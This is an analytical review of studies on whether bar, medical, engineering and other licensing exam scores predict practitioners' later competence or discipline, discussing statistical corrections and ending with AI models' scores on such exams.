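Each participant named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, and the researchers asked them to rate the participant on Shultz and Zedeck's 26 factors. The scales run from 1 to 5 and describe typical conduct at each level. Participants also rated themselves on five skills. The researchers used each participant's score from their first attempt at the exam, so they could include 84 people who failed at first and passed later. They adjusted for age, gender, race and the time since the exam.

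| Who gave the rating | Rise in rating for a bar score one standard deviation higher | The same rise in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyers themselves | 1% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Peers | 0% | 0 | No |
| Supervisors | 2% | 0.10 | Yes |
| Judges | 4% | 0.20 | Yes |

The percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. Scott and colleagues divided the change in points by 5, the top of the scale. But the scale starts at 1, and they note that the ratings ran from about 3 to 5. The judges' 0.2-point change is a tenth of that range.

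A fairer unit is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much lawyers' ratings differ from one another. For the self-ratings it was 0.44 points, so the rise of 0.05 is about 0.11 standard deviations. The judges' 0.2 points would be 0.45 standard deviations if their ratings varied as much as the self-ratings, and 0.23 if they varied twice as much. Judges seem to have used more of the scale than lawyers did, so the true figure is probably between the two.

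In a simpler analysis without adjustments, neither the overall score nor passing on the first attempt explained more than 12 percent of the variation in any group's ratings. The correlation is the square root of the share explained, so it was at most about 0.35. The Pennsylvania data on doctors implied a correlation of only about 0.14 between a doctor's score and effect on mortality. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a judge may admire the same fluent writing that an exam grader rewards, while a patient's survival doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Still, the Nevada paper's description, "little relationship", is harsh for a correlation that may reach 0.35 for some raters. In *The Nevada Plan*, published in a magazine for the state's lawyers, Trachok (2024), a co-author of the paper and former chair of Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners, more mildly called the correlation "slight,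 yet measurable".

The people who failed at first give better support to the harsh reading. About half of them got ratings at or above the average from each kind of rater. UC Law SF (2025) publicised this result as striking. (The law school's chancellor, David Faigman, is another co-author, and he had argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that California's exam fails too many graduates.) Half is roughly what one would expect if failing the exam revealed nothing about a lawyer. The 84 people were the bottom 16 percent of participants, so it is possible to work out how many of them should have had above-average ratings if the exam did reveal something. These figures assume that scores and ratings follow bell curves:

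| Correlation between scores and ratings | Share of the bottom 16 percent with above-average ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.35 | 29% |

With only 84 people, a true figure of 44 percent could easily show up as half, but 29 percent could not. For most kinds of rater the correlation is therefore probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.35. (If a few very low ratings pulled the average down, more than half of all the lawyers would have been above it, and the result would say less in the exam's disfavour.)

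The ratings may be too favourable, because lawyers chose their own raters and few people would nominate a supervisor who thinks badly of them. No peer gave an average rating below 2.5. Raters who thought highly of a lawyer in one area also tended to do so in the others, to the point that a single factor could summarise all 26 ratings from each kind of rater. Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales measure one thing, effectiveness as a lawyer. But a supervisor's general liking for a new lawyer might have shaped all 26 ratings. It would be surprising if skill at negotiating, writing and coping with stress were so closely related, given how poorly a doctor's performance on one case predicts performance on the next.

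Supervisors, peers and judges also agreed only modestly about who was good, so exam scores can't closely match all of their ratings.

Multiple-choice scores explained up to 10 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with at most 3 percent for the performance test, the part of the exam most like legal work, and at most 2 percent for the essays on Nevada law. In Britain, by contrast, clinical exams predicted sanctions against doctors better than multiple-choice papers did. Some of the gap between the parts may be due to chance variation in scores. If the parts were as reliable as Case's 2008 figures suggest, correcting for this would raise the largest possible correlation from 0.17 to about 0.26 for the performance test and from 0.32 to 0.33 for multiple choice, which would still be slightly ahead.

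In AccessLex's newsletter on bar exam research, *Raising the Bar* (2023), three of the researchers accept that there is probably some score below which nobody should get a licence. They don't know what that score is, and their study couldn't have found it, because everyone in it had eventually passed.

### Estimating scores to predict discipline

California publishes lawyers' disciplinary records but not their bar scores, so Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, estimated the scores. They collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted from 1975 to 2016, including where each had studied. They then estimated the average bar score of each law school's graduates from the typical admission test scores of its entering students. Every graduate of a school therefore has the same estimated score, regardless of their grades.

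Anderson and Muller's estimates of school averages seem to be good. Stanford's graduates averaged 1620 on California's 2,000-point scale in July 2016, and the estimate was 1605. The University of Southern California's graduates averaged 1562, and the estimate was 1570.

They then fitted an equation to nearly 105,000 lawyers. If $p$ is the chance that a lawyer has been disciplined, $s$ is the estimated score on the 200-point scale (California's score divided by ten), and $t$ is the number of years since admission, the equation is

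$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 15.98 - 0.138s - 0.186t + 0.0016st$$

The last term lets the effect of the score change over a career. After 35 years, the equation gives these chances:

| Bar score (2,000-point scale) | Chance of discipline within 35 years |
|---|---|
| 1552.5, the average for people who passed first time | 3.7% |
| 1440, California's pass mark when they wrote | 8.8% |
| 1390, California's pass mark since 2020 | 12.7% |
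| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1330, New York's pass mark | 19% |

On these figures, a lawyer who barely passed with a score of 1350 would be nearly twice as likely to face discipline as one who barely passed with 1440.

The effect is suspiciously large. At 35 years, each extra point on the 200-point scale lowers the odds of discipline by about 8 percent, so the odds fall by about two thirds over the 14 points that Anderson and Muller use as a standard deviation. On the British GPs' knowledge exam, for which Wakeford and colleagues had each doctor's actual score, one standard deviation went with a fall of about 45 percent. The Californian equation compares law schools, whose students differ in family background and later jobs as well as in bar scores, so its estimate of the exam's effect may include the effects of those other differences.

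The predictions for low scores also go beyond the data. Lawyers from schools with an estimated average of 1350 are in the records only because they themselves met a much higher pass mark. Nobody has observed the careers of Californians whom the old mark of 1440 kept out. Anderson and Muller acknowledge this problem and suspect that it makes their estimate too low, but accept that the estimate could be too high.

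To check the equation, Anderson and Muller used each lawyer's month of admission, which California does publish. Most people admitted in December had passed the July exam on their first attempt, while more than half of those admitted in June had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7 percent of the December group had been disciplined, compared with 9.1 percent of the June group. Since each group included both first-time passers and repeaters, they worked backwards to estimate that about 3.8 percent of first-time passers and 12.6 percent of repeaters had been disciplined.

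The first figure almost exactly matches the equation's prediction, but the second initially does not. Repeaters averaged 1367.5 on their first attempt, and the equation predicts about 15 percent for that score. Anderson and Muller reasoned that the repeaters' true level was probably a little above 1400, because they all did better later. Using that level lowers the prediction to 12 percent. The adjustment is sensible, but without it the prediction would not closely match the second figure.

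This check is more convincing than the equation because it doesn't rely on school averages. It is good evidence that Californians who fail the exam at first are more likely to be disciplined later, but it can't separate the effect of failing from the effects of other factors associated with failing.

When California lowered its bar exam pass mark in 2020, it unintentionally began a more direct test of whether scores predict good practice. But lawyers there face virtually no public discipline in their first ten years, so the first results won't come until the 2030s.

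### Tennessee and Connecticut

Two smaller studies used real exam results. In one, Jeffrey Kinsler studied 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee and found, as Scott and colleagues report, that those who needed two attempts at the exam had twice the risk of discipline of those who needed one. According to *A literature review of some studies about the bar exam*, a post on Muller's blog Excess of Democracy, Kinsler also found that lawyers who needed more attempts were disciplined more for incompetence and for lack of diligence, which includes failing to communicate with clients. Diligence is a plausible link between the exam and later discipline, since someone who puts off studying for the bar may also put off returning a client's calls. Wakeford and colleagues similarly suggested that study habits might explain their results for doctors.

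*The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) describes a study in which Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman used Connecticut bar application files to compare lawyers admitted from 1989 to 1992 who were later disciplined with a random sample of those who weren't. Only about 2.4 percent of the lawyers admitted in those years had been disciplined by 2009. Lawyers with better law school grades were less likely to be disciplined, as were graduates of higher-ranked law schools, whose likelihood was 1.7 percentage points lower. Men were 2.5 points more likely than women to be disciplined.

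Failing the bar exam also predicted discipline in Connecticut, but only when the researchers left law school grades and rank out of the model. Anderson and Muller attribute this to grades being an excellent predictor of bar scores. They are probably right, in which case a state that already has an applicant's transcript may learn almost nothing more about the risk of discipline from the bar result.

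The Connecticut researchers also used everything in the files to try to predict which individuals would be disciplined. Their model correctly classified all 1,198 lawyers with clean records but identified only 2 of the 145 who had been disciplined. It missed the others mostly because discipline is rare, and the model predicted it only when the estimated chance was above 50 percent. According to the Law School Admission Council's summary, *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, even a fact that doubles the risk raises it only from about 2.5 percent to 5 percent, and regulators would be unlikely to turn someone away over a 5 percent risk.

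By Anderson and Muller's figures, a state that turns away people who score 1350 excludes about five who would never have been disciplined for every one who would have been. The state can defend this on the grounds that the exam tests necessary knowledge, but not as a forecast of misconduct.

### How much the discipline results are worth

William Wesley Patton, a retired law professor, has been the main critic of this research. In *144 is not the answer* (2017), he quoted Anderson and Muller's admissions that their data were imperfect and that they had made many assumptions. *A Rebuttal to Kinsler's and to Anderson and Muller's Studies* (2019) argues that a correlation between low scores and discipline doesn't show that one causes the other, and that the data don't justify drastic remedies such as making it harder to get into law school.

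Anderson and Muller had conceded the point about causes, and they offered several explanations for the link that have nothing to do with knowing the law. Graduates of less prestigious schools more often practise alone, and in one year sole practitioners accounted for 78 percent of the disciplinary cases that California prosecuted and completed. A lawyer at a large firm may never handle a client's money, while a sole practitioner has to do so without an accounts department. Graduates of elite schools may also be better at hiding misconduct or defending themselves. Anderson and Muller declined to say whether California should lower its pass mark, because a lower mark would provide more lawyers for people who can't afford one now.

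They reply to critics that the cause doesn't matter for predicting what a lower pass mark would do. If people with lower scores are disciplined more often, for whatever reason, admitting more of them will lead to more disciplinary cases. This is a fair argument about forecasting, provided that the new lawyers take the same kinds of job as the existing low scorers. But it doesn't support the claim that the exam measures competence. A low score might predict discipline only because low scorers more often work alone, in which case a state would protect clients better by helping sole practitioners manage their offices.

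Discipline is also a poor measure of how well lawyers do their work. Scott and colleagues point out that only about 0.25 percent of American lawyers were disciplined in 2019. Alabama and Iowa publicly disciplined about 1 percent of their lawyers that year, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island, and differences in the quality of lawyers' work are unlikely to explain a gap that large. In Connecticut, only about 4 percent of violations concerned the duty of competence. States learn of misconduct mainly from complaints, so lawyers whose victims can't easily complain are less likely to be disciplined. Scott and colleagues cite Patton's example of prosecutors, whose misconduct states rarely punish.

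Anderson and Muller also mention that California often makes disciplined lawyers retake the bar exam before they can practise again. Between 2011 and 2018, these lawyers passed on only 37 of 360 attempts, though all of them had passed the exam before. Judging whether disciplined lawyers do unusually badly requires a comparison with lawyers of the same age who had not been disciplined, and the closest comparison is not encouraging.

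According to Scott and colleagues, in 2021 a researcher named Foster persuaded 16 practising lawyers, all identified as "super lawyers", to take a mock version of the multiple-choice exam. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. Unlike a disciplined lawyer whose income depended on passing, the 16 had no reason to study or even to try very hard. The group was tiny and included no ordinary lawyers, so the result can't show whether better lawyers get better scores. It does suggest that a successful lawyer can forget much of what the exam tests. This is a problem for Kane's argument that licensing exams test knowledge that safe practice requires, although a new lawyer who hasn't yet specialised may need more of that knowledge than a tax lawyer with thirty years' experience.

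### States that began to require the exam

Archer and colleagues complained that no country had tried a medical licensing exam in some places and not in others. American law comes close to this experiment. In the 1980s, four states abolished the *diploma privilege*, which had let some law graduates practise without taking a bar exam. (Wisconsin still has it.) Kyle Rozema compared lawyers admitted with and without the exam to see whether requiring it made them less likely to be disciplined.

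The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. A small gap then opened and grew after twenty years. Excess of Democracy quotes estimates from a 2020 draft. Of the lawyers who had to take the exam, 4.5 percent were sanctioned within 25 years, and without the exam between 4.6 and 6.5 percent would have been. By these estimates, the requirement prevented between one sanction per 1,000 lawyers and one per 50.

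This is better evidence about the exam's effect than any of the correlations, because Rozema compared lawyers before and after a rule change rather than strong candidates with weak ones. However, the delay before the benefit appeared is strange. If the exam protected clients by keeping out people who didn't know enough law, one would expect the benefit to appear early, while new lawyers were relying on what they had learned for the exam. Discipline generally comes late in a career, which may explain some of the delay. The effect might also come from changes in who went to law school or what the schools taught once every graduate had to take the exam.

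A benefit at the top of Rozema's range would still be worth having, but if the benefit were at the bottom, it would be hard to justify the months that every new lawyer must spend studying for the exam.

### What states did with the evidence

AccessLex's newsletter reports that Nevada's supreme court soon set up a commission on other ways of measuring competence, partly because of the Nevada results. In *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, Weatherford (2025) explains that the court approved the three-part Nevada Comprehensive Licensing Examination in May 2025 to replace the two-and-a-half-day exam. Under the commission's initial plan, students would take a multiple-choice exam on basic legal subjects after their first year of law school and a performance test written by the state bar after graduating. They would also complete a period of supervised practice,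 either in their final year or afterwards.

Scott and colleagues argue that their results support this plan, but the results only partly support it. The plan keeps multiple choice, which did best in their study, and also a performance test, which did badly. They suggest that the national performance test may not reflect legal practice in Nevada and that a local one might do better, which is possible but untested.

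Their case for supervised practice rests partly on the finding that lawyers who took the exam longer ago got higher ratings. They warn against reading much into this, since they included years since the exam only as an adjustment. Supervised practice probably does make people better lawyers, but that doesn't make it a good way to decide who should get a licence, because the decision would then depend on supervisors' judgment. In Nevada, supervisors agreed only modestly with peers and judges about the same lawyers. In American hospitals, supervisors' ratings of new doctors predicted complaints and satisfaction but not deaths.

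Other states are also moving away from a single exam. *Bar Examination* (2025), a law review article, describes how California and Utah, like Nevada, are developing ways to test competence without the NextGen exam. It also covers routes to a licence through supervised work or law school courses. In 2024, Oregon opened a supervised route in which candidates submit a portfolio of their work.

Washington has also been preparing a portfolio route. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) justifies it by claiming that multiple studies have concluded that bar performance doesn't predict whether someone will be an effective or ethical lawyer. Its source is the Nevada study, which found a weak link with effectiveness rather than none. The claim about ethics is harder to defend, because the studies in California, Tennessee and Connecticut all found that people who did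 worse on the bar exam were more likely to be disciplined. A better argument for the portfolio route is that these links are too weak, and their causes too uncertain, to justify making one exam the only route to a license.

### Engineering

There is much less evidence for engineering. No published study seems to have linked results on the PE exam, the final licensing exam, to structural failures, insurance claims or discipline. Researchers have studied the FE exam, including its reliability and validity in 2007, but most candidates take it around graduation, years before they are responsible for a design. Even if FE scores were perfectly reliable, that wouldn't show whether high scorers go on to design safer bridges.

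One difficulty is that few failures are one person's fault. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The original design already fell short of the city's building code. The steel fabricator then proposed a change that doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineering firm approved it without checking the connection properly. Missouri eventually revoked the licences of two engineers, so a researcher would have only two exam records to study from one of the worst structural failures in American history, even though it was investigated in great detail.

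Most engineering mistakes never cause a structure to fail. Building codes require structures to carry more than their expected load, colleagues check calculations, and city officials review plans before construction begins. A weak engineer's error may therefore be corrected on a drawing, and no public database records such corrections. As a result, a safe bridge is poor evidence that any one engineer is competent, or that the licensing exam predicts good practice.

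Serious errors that get through all these checks are rare enough to make the statistics difficult. Suppose that one engineer in 1,000 makes such an error in ten years, and that engineers with below-average scores make twice as many as those with above-average scores. The two rates are then about 1.33 and 0.67 per 1,000. The number of engineers a researcher needs in each group is roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

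where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, and 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. The answer is about 35,000 in each group, or 70,000 engineers followed for ten years. A study of a few hundred volunteers, like the one in Nevada, would almost certainly find nothing even if the exam predicted serious errors very well.

Comparing licensed engineers with those who don't need a licence would not reliably show whether the PE exam predicts good practice, because any difference could come from the work, the employer or the type of person who chooses each job. Many engineers who don't need a licence work for manufacturers, designing products such as cars and machinery, and some have never taken the exam. Their work differs from that of engineers who design public buildings, and when a car has a dangerous fault, the manufacturer recalls it without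 naming an engineer.

Discipline of engineers would be easier to study. State boards already discipline named engineers, and NCEES runs the exams those engineers passed, so the two could link their records much as Wakeford and colleagues did for British doctors. Such a study would share the weaknesses of the research on lawyers, since boards also punish offences that have little to do with technical skill, but it would provide the first direct evidence on whether engineers who score higher on the exam practise any better.

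## Why the measured link between exams and practice is weak

Researchers who compare exam scores with later performance in practice mostly find a weak link. Either the exams miss most of what makes a good practitioner, or they capture a good deal of it and the studies can't detect it. The first explanation would support the argument that a finite test can't measure open-ended competence, but the second would not. Defenders of licensing exams prefer the second, which has some respectable statistical support.

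### Noisy records of practice

Suppose that an error-free exam and an error-free record of people's work would have a correlation of 0.50. Random error in either one weakens the correlation that a researcher observes:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx} \times r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the exam and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the criterion. If these are 0.93 and 0.40, the observed correlation is $0.50 \times \sqrt{0.372}$, or about 0.30.

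Nearly all of the loss in correlation comes from the criterion, the measure of practice. A perfectly reliable exam would raise the correlation only from 0.305 to 0.316, so adding questions would barely increase it.

A criterion reliability of 0.40 is low but plausible. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that estimates of agreement between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee average between 0.52 and 0.60, and that agreement is lower in complex jobs, at about 0.48.

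Death rates are no better as a measure of practice. Each doctor in the Pennsylvania mortality data had about 87 patients, of whom two or three died. Applying the formula for an exam's reliability to patients instead of questions gives a doctor's death rate a reliability of about 0.30, ignoring differences between patients and hospitals. Each doctor would need about 1,800 such patients for the death rate to reach the 0.90 reliability that bar examiners expect of an exam.

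### The people who failed

People who never pass never practise, so they have no outcomes to study. Losing them narrows the range of scores, which weakens the correlation. This is *range restriction*. If $u$ is the spread of scores among licensed people divided by the spread among all candidates, and $r$ is the correlation among all candidates, then the correlation among licensed people is

$$r_{\text{licensed}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2(1 - u^2)}}$$

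With $u = 0.6$, the correlation of 0.30 from the example above falls to 0.19, and exam scores explain less than 4 percent of the variation in people's work. A true correlation of 0.50 would explain 25 percent. An exam could therefore be a fairly good guide to competence and still look almost useless in a study of licensed practitioners.

But a value of 0.6 means that about half of all candidates never get a licence. The damage is much smaller when most people pass (these figures assume that scores follow a bell curve):

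| Share of candidates who eventually pass | Remaining spread ($u$) | Correlation among licensed people | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9.3% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.28 | 7.7% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 3.6% |

American licensing exams are near the top of this table. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (Markovic, 2022) cites an estimate that only 5 percent of graduates of accredited law schools take the bar exam and never pass it. Nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes. People who never pass are missing from the data on practice, but they are too few to explain much of the weak link in either profession.

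Defenders of the exams might correctly point out that medical and law schools have already turned away many weaker people, so the candidates are a narrow group. If a researcher gave the USMLE to random members of the public and then let them treat patients, scores would correlate very strongly with patient survival. But a state licenses only people with medical degrees, so it needs to know what the exam adds to the degree, and the narrow group is the right one for measuring that.

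### Outcomes that hardly ever happen

Discipline causes a different problem. Suppose that lawyers' carelessness follows a bell curve, that it has a correlation of 0.50 with low exam scores, and that the state disciplines only the most careless few. The researcher sees a yes or no for each lawyer, not the degree of carelessness, and the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

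where $p$ is the share of lawyers disciplined and $h$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off that share.

| Share disciplined | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.29 |
| 2.5% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.13 |
| 0.25% | 0.08 |

The British data on doctors show how misleading this can be. Low scorers had far higher odds of a sanction than high scorers. Yet because the regulator sanctioned little more than 1 percent of doctors, the link amounts to a correlation of only about 0.08. Reversing the formula gives about 0.27. For rare outcomes, then, some of the apparent weakness is real and some comes from using the wrong statistic. (Studies that report odds, as most of the mortality and discipline studies do, avoid this particular problem.)

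### How far to trust the corrections

Anyone can run these formulas backwards, starting from a weak observed correlation and working up to a strong "true" one. The answer depends heavily on what they assume. Take an observed correlation of 0.19 and an exam reliability of 0.93:

| Assumed criterion reliability | Assumed remaining spread | "True" correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
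| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A researcher who doesn't know the reliability or the spread can get widely different answers by assuming different values. The corrections also magnify sampling error. With 200 practitioners, the 95 percent interval around 0.19 runs from about 0.06 to 0.32. The middle row's assumptions widen it to 0.15 to 0.81, which is compatible with either a poor exam or an excellent one.

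Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have faced the same problem. For years their standard figure for the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance was 0.51. The average correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28. Correcting for unreliability in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

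Sackett and colleagues found that the last step was a mistake. Most of the studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Selecting people by interview narrows the spread of their test scores only slightly, usually by less than 10 percent. The correction assumed that the spread had shrunk by a third, which could happen only if employers had been very choosy and had used something almost identical to the test. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the spread had shrunk by 6 percent. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used and taught such corrections themselves.

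| Way of choosing staff | Old estimate of correlation with job performance | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Some of the changes also reflect newer studies. The revised estimates still correct for unreliable ratings but mostly omit the correction for range restriction.

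Of the hiring methods compared, job knowledge tests are the most like a licensing exam. They predicted job performance fairly well, and better than work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job. That fits the odd result from Nevada, where multiple-choice questions predicted lawyers' ratings better than the performance test did.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects to the revision, arguing that Sackett and colleagues mostly just undo the corrections, assuming that most of the studies tested existing employees. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but thinks it is dubious to use any corrected correlation to choose staff.

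Licensing differs from hiring in a way that favours the correction. States really do select people on the exam, so some adjustment for the missing failures is legitimate. But its size has to come from the actual pass rate, and with 95 percent passing it is tiny. The Pennsylvania data implied a correlation of about 0.14 between a doctor's score and that doctor's effect on mortality. The model behind that figure had already separated differences between doctors from luck, so correcting for a noisy death rate would count the same excuse twice. Adjusting for a 5 percent failure rate raises 0.14 to 0.16. Even the drastic assumption that half of all candidates fail for good raises it only to 0.23. (Neither figure allows for the part that patients and colleagues play in what the model credits to doctors.)

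The range restriction formula also assumes that the relation between scores and quality is a straight line, with the same slope below the pass mark as above it. Kane's defence of licensing exams suggests instead that quality should fall steeply below some score and be nearly flat above it. In the extreme case, an exam would keep out every dangerous candidate and do nothing else. The correlation between scores and quality among those who passed would then be zero, and the formula would leave it at zero. A useless exam could produce the same result, so researchers need evidence beyond data on licensed people to tell the two apart.

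### Changing the rules

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places or periods with different rules instead of individual scores. These comparisons test whether requiring an exam improves the quality of service, which is a slightly different question from whether the exam ranks people correctly. An exam may rank people correctly even if requiring it does nothing for the quality of service.

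Angrist and Guryan (2007), in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, explain how a licensing test can raise or lower the average quality of teachers, even if it has real predictive power. The test raises quality by giving schools information that lets them avoid some weak applicants. But it takes time and effort, so some people with good alternatives never apply. Because scores are imperfect, schools also have to turn away good applicants who had a bad day, while hiring weaker ones who got lucky.

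"Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?" compared American school districts between 1987 and 2000, as more states began to require tests for new teachers. It adjusted for permanent differences between states and, in the pay analysis, for each state's existing trend. Testing laws raised teachers' pay by 3 to 5 percent, as one would expect if fewer people could enter the job. The study found no clear rise in teacher quality, which it measured mainly by the selectivity of the colleges teachers had attended. The share of new teachers who were Hispanic fell by about two percentage points, a large drop from a base of around 5 percent.

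Applicants who passed Praxis II, the most widely used exam, had scored 224 points higher on the SAT college admission test than those who failed. But only 13 percent failed, and turning them away should have raised the average SAT score at new teachers' colleges by about six points. For teachers with less than four years' experience, a basic skills test raised that average by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about six points either way. A six-point rise is barely within that margin, so the study is evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence about a small one. Selective colleges also may not produce better teachers.

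Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, used a better measure of quality, the dental health of young Air Force recruits. They used the recruits' dental records to compare states with strict and lenient licensing. According to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), the strictest states passed fewer than 80 percent of candidates and restricted the entry of dentists licensed elsewhere, while the most lenient passed more than 90 percent and let such dentists in. Strict licensing made no difference to the recruits' dental health, but it raised prices by 14 to 16 percent and dentists' incomes by 10 percent.

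The study compares states with strict exams to states with lenient ones, so it can't show what would happen with no exam at all. The states may also differ in other ways that affect teeth, such as diet. And if strict licensing made dentists better but more expensive, people might have gone less often, and the two effects could have cancelled out, leaving patients paying more for no improvement in their teeth.

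The evidence from accountancy concerns a change in required schooling while the exam stayed in place. From 1983 onwards, states raised the college work they required of certified public accountants from 120 credit hours to 150, roughly a fifth year of study. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) uses the states' different starting dates to estimate that the rule reduced the number of first-time exam candidates by 15 percent. The rule deterred both people who would have failed all four parts of the exam and people who would have passed all four at one sitting. Barrios also followed the careers of more than 23,000 accountants through their online résumés, and those who had met the new rule were promoted no faster and stayed no longer with their firms.

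The result weakens the case for replacing exams with more required education, though promotion is a rough measure of quality and candidates could fill the extra hours with almost any course. Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants?* reports that at least half the states are now creating routes to a license that require less education.

Law, like teaching, allows a comparison of licensing with and without an exam. Wisconsin still admits graduates of its own law schools without a bar exam, under a rule called diploma privilege. Markovic found that these lawyers had the same rate of public discipline as Wisconsin lawyers who had taken a bar exam. One state agency disciplines both groups, so the comparison isn't affected by the large differences between states in how readily they punish lawyers. But most of the lawyers who took the exam studied in other states, and their jobs and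 clients may differ from those of the Wisconsin graduates.

Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, avoids some of these problems by comparing lawyers in the four states that abolished diploma privilege with lawyers in nearby states whose rules stayed the same. Going by Marquette Law School's list of states that still had the privilege in 1980, the four were Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia. The published conclusion, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), is firmer than the 2020 draft's. Requiring the exam cut the share of lawyers sanctioned within 25 years from 5.1 to 3.9 percent, or by about one lawyer in 83.

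The effect is too large to come only from keeping people out. If 5 percent of graduates never passed and their absence explained the whole drop, about 28 percent of them would have been sanctioned had they practised, seven times the rate among everyone else. If 10 percent never passed, the figure would be about 16 percent, which is still very high.

Other factors probably contributed to the result. Rozema notes that the same states added an ethics exam and changed the rules on applicants with felony convictions around the same time, so the estimate reflects all of these changes together. Studying for the bar may also have made some graduates better lawyers. Rozema also had to estimate how many lawyers the affected schools produced after the change, and all four states were small.

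### Just above and just below the line

In New York, a candidate who scores 266 on the bar exam can get a licence and one who scores 265 can't. Luck moves scores by much more than one point, so the two are almost equally able, and chance more or less decides which of them passes. Economists like such cut-offs because they come close to a random experiment. A researcher could compare many people just above and just below the pass mark, then include a wider range of scores to see how quality changes with score on both sides. If complaints rose steeply as scores fell below the pass mark but stayed flat above it, Kane would be right and the pass mark would be in a sensible place.

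People who fail a licensing exam have no clients, so there is no work of theirs to compare with that of people who pass. Most retake the exam and pass, but by then they have studied for several more months, and comparing them with people who passed the first time would largely measure the effect of that extra study. Others give up and go into other work. Someone who fails the New York bar exam with a score of 265 could transfer the score to Missouri and practise there, but people willing to move to another state for a licence probably differ from others who fail.

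Studies also need very large samples, because people who score just above and just below a cutoff differ very little, and their outcomes should too. If 2.5 percent of one group and 3 percent of the other were eventually disciplined, a researcher would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The design is more practical where people can work without passing. Board certification is legally voluntary, so a doctor who narrowly fails can go on treating patients, and hospitals record those patients' outcomes. In Washington State, Cowan and Goldhaber (2018) studied a licensing test that the state introduced in 2010 for teachers who already had tenure. Those teachers normally had five years to pass and taught throughout, so researchers could measure pupils' progress even under teachers who had failed.

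## How AI systems score on licensing exams and what the scores mean

In early 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT scored close to the pass mark of the USMLE, and the company's next model, GPT-4, soon beat the mark by more than 20 points, according to *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026). In a more famous result, Daniel Katz and co-authors reported that GPT-4 had passed the Uniform Bar Examination at about the 90th percentile of human candidates. But a percentile depends on the comparison group, and Eric Martínez argued in a re-evaluation that this one relied on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed in July. Against more representative groups, the same GPT-4 answers ranked somewhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles, according to the summary in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues,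 2025).

### Scores in 2026

The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on multiple-choice medical exams. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 combinations of a text-generating model and its settings, such as how long it reasons before answering, on all 1,273 test questions in MedQA, a public collection of USMLE-style questions. Scores ranged from 78 to 97 percent, while the USMLE's pass mark is usually estimated at about 60 percent. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on Japan's national medical exam. Scores are a little lower on specialist material. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, GPT-5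 scored 87.6 percent on questions for kidney specialists renewing their board certification, and the older GPT-4o scored 69.9 percent.

The most informative recent results come from Spain, because the health ministry publishes how people did on each question. Its exams are for specialist training posts rather than licences, but they resemble licensing exams, with about 200 multiple-choice questions each. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested 12 configurations on the January 2026 exams, using GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in three sizes, each with two versions of the instructions. The best configuration answered 94.8 percent of 839 questions correctly.

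| Exam | Best AI configuration | Teaching staff's agreement with the official answers | Average candidate, on questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.5% | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Nursing | 90.9% | 93.2% | 61.7% |
| Psychology | 92.9% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Pharmacy | 98.1% | 93.7% | 65.6% |

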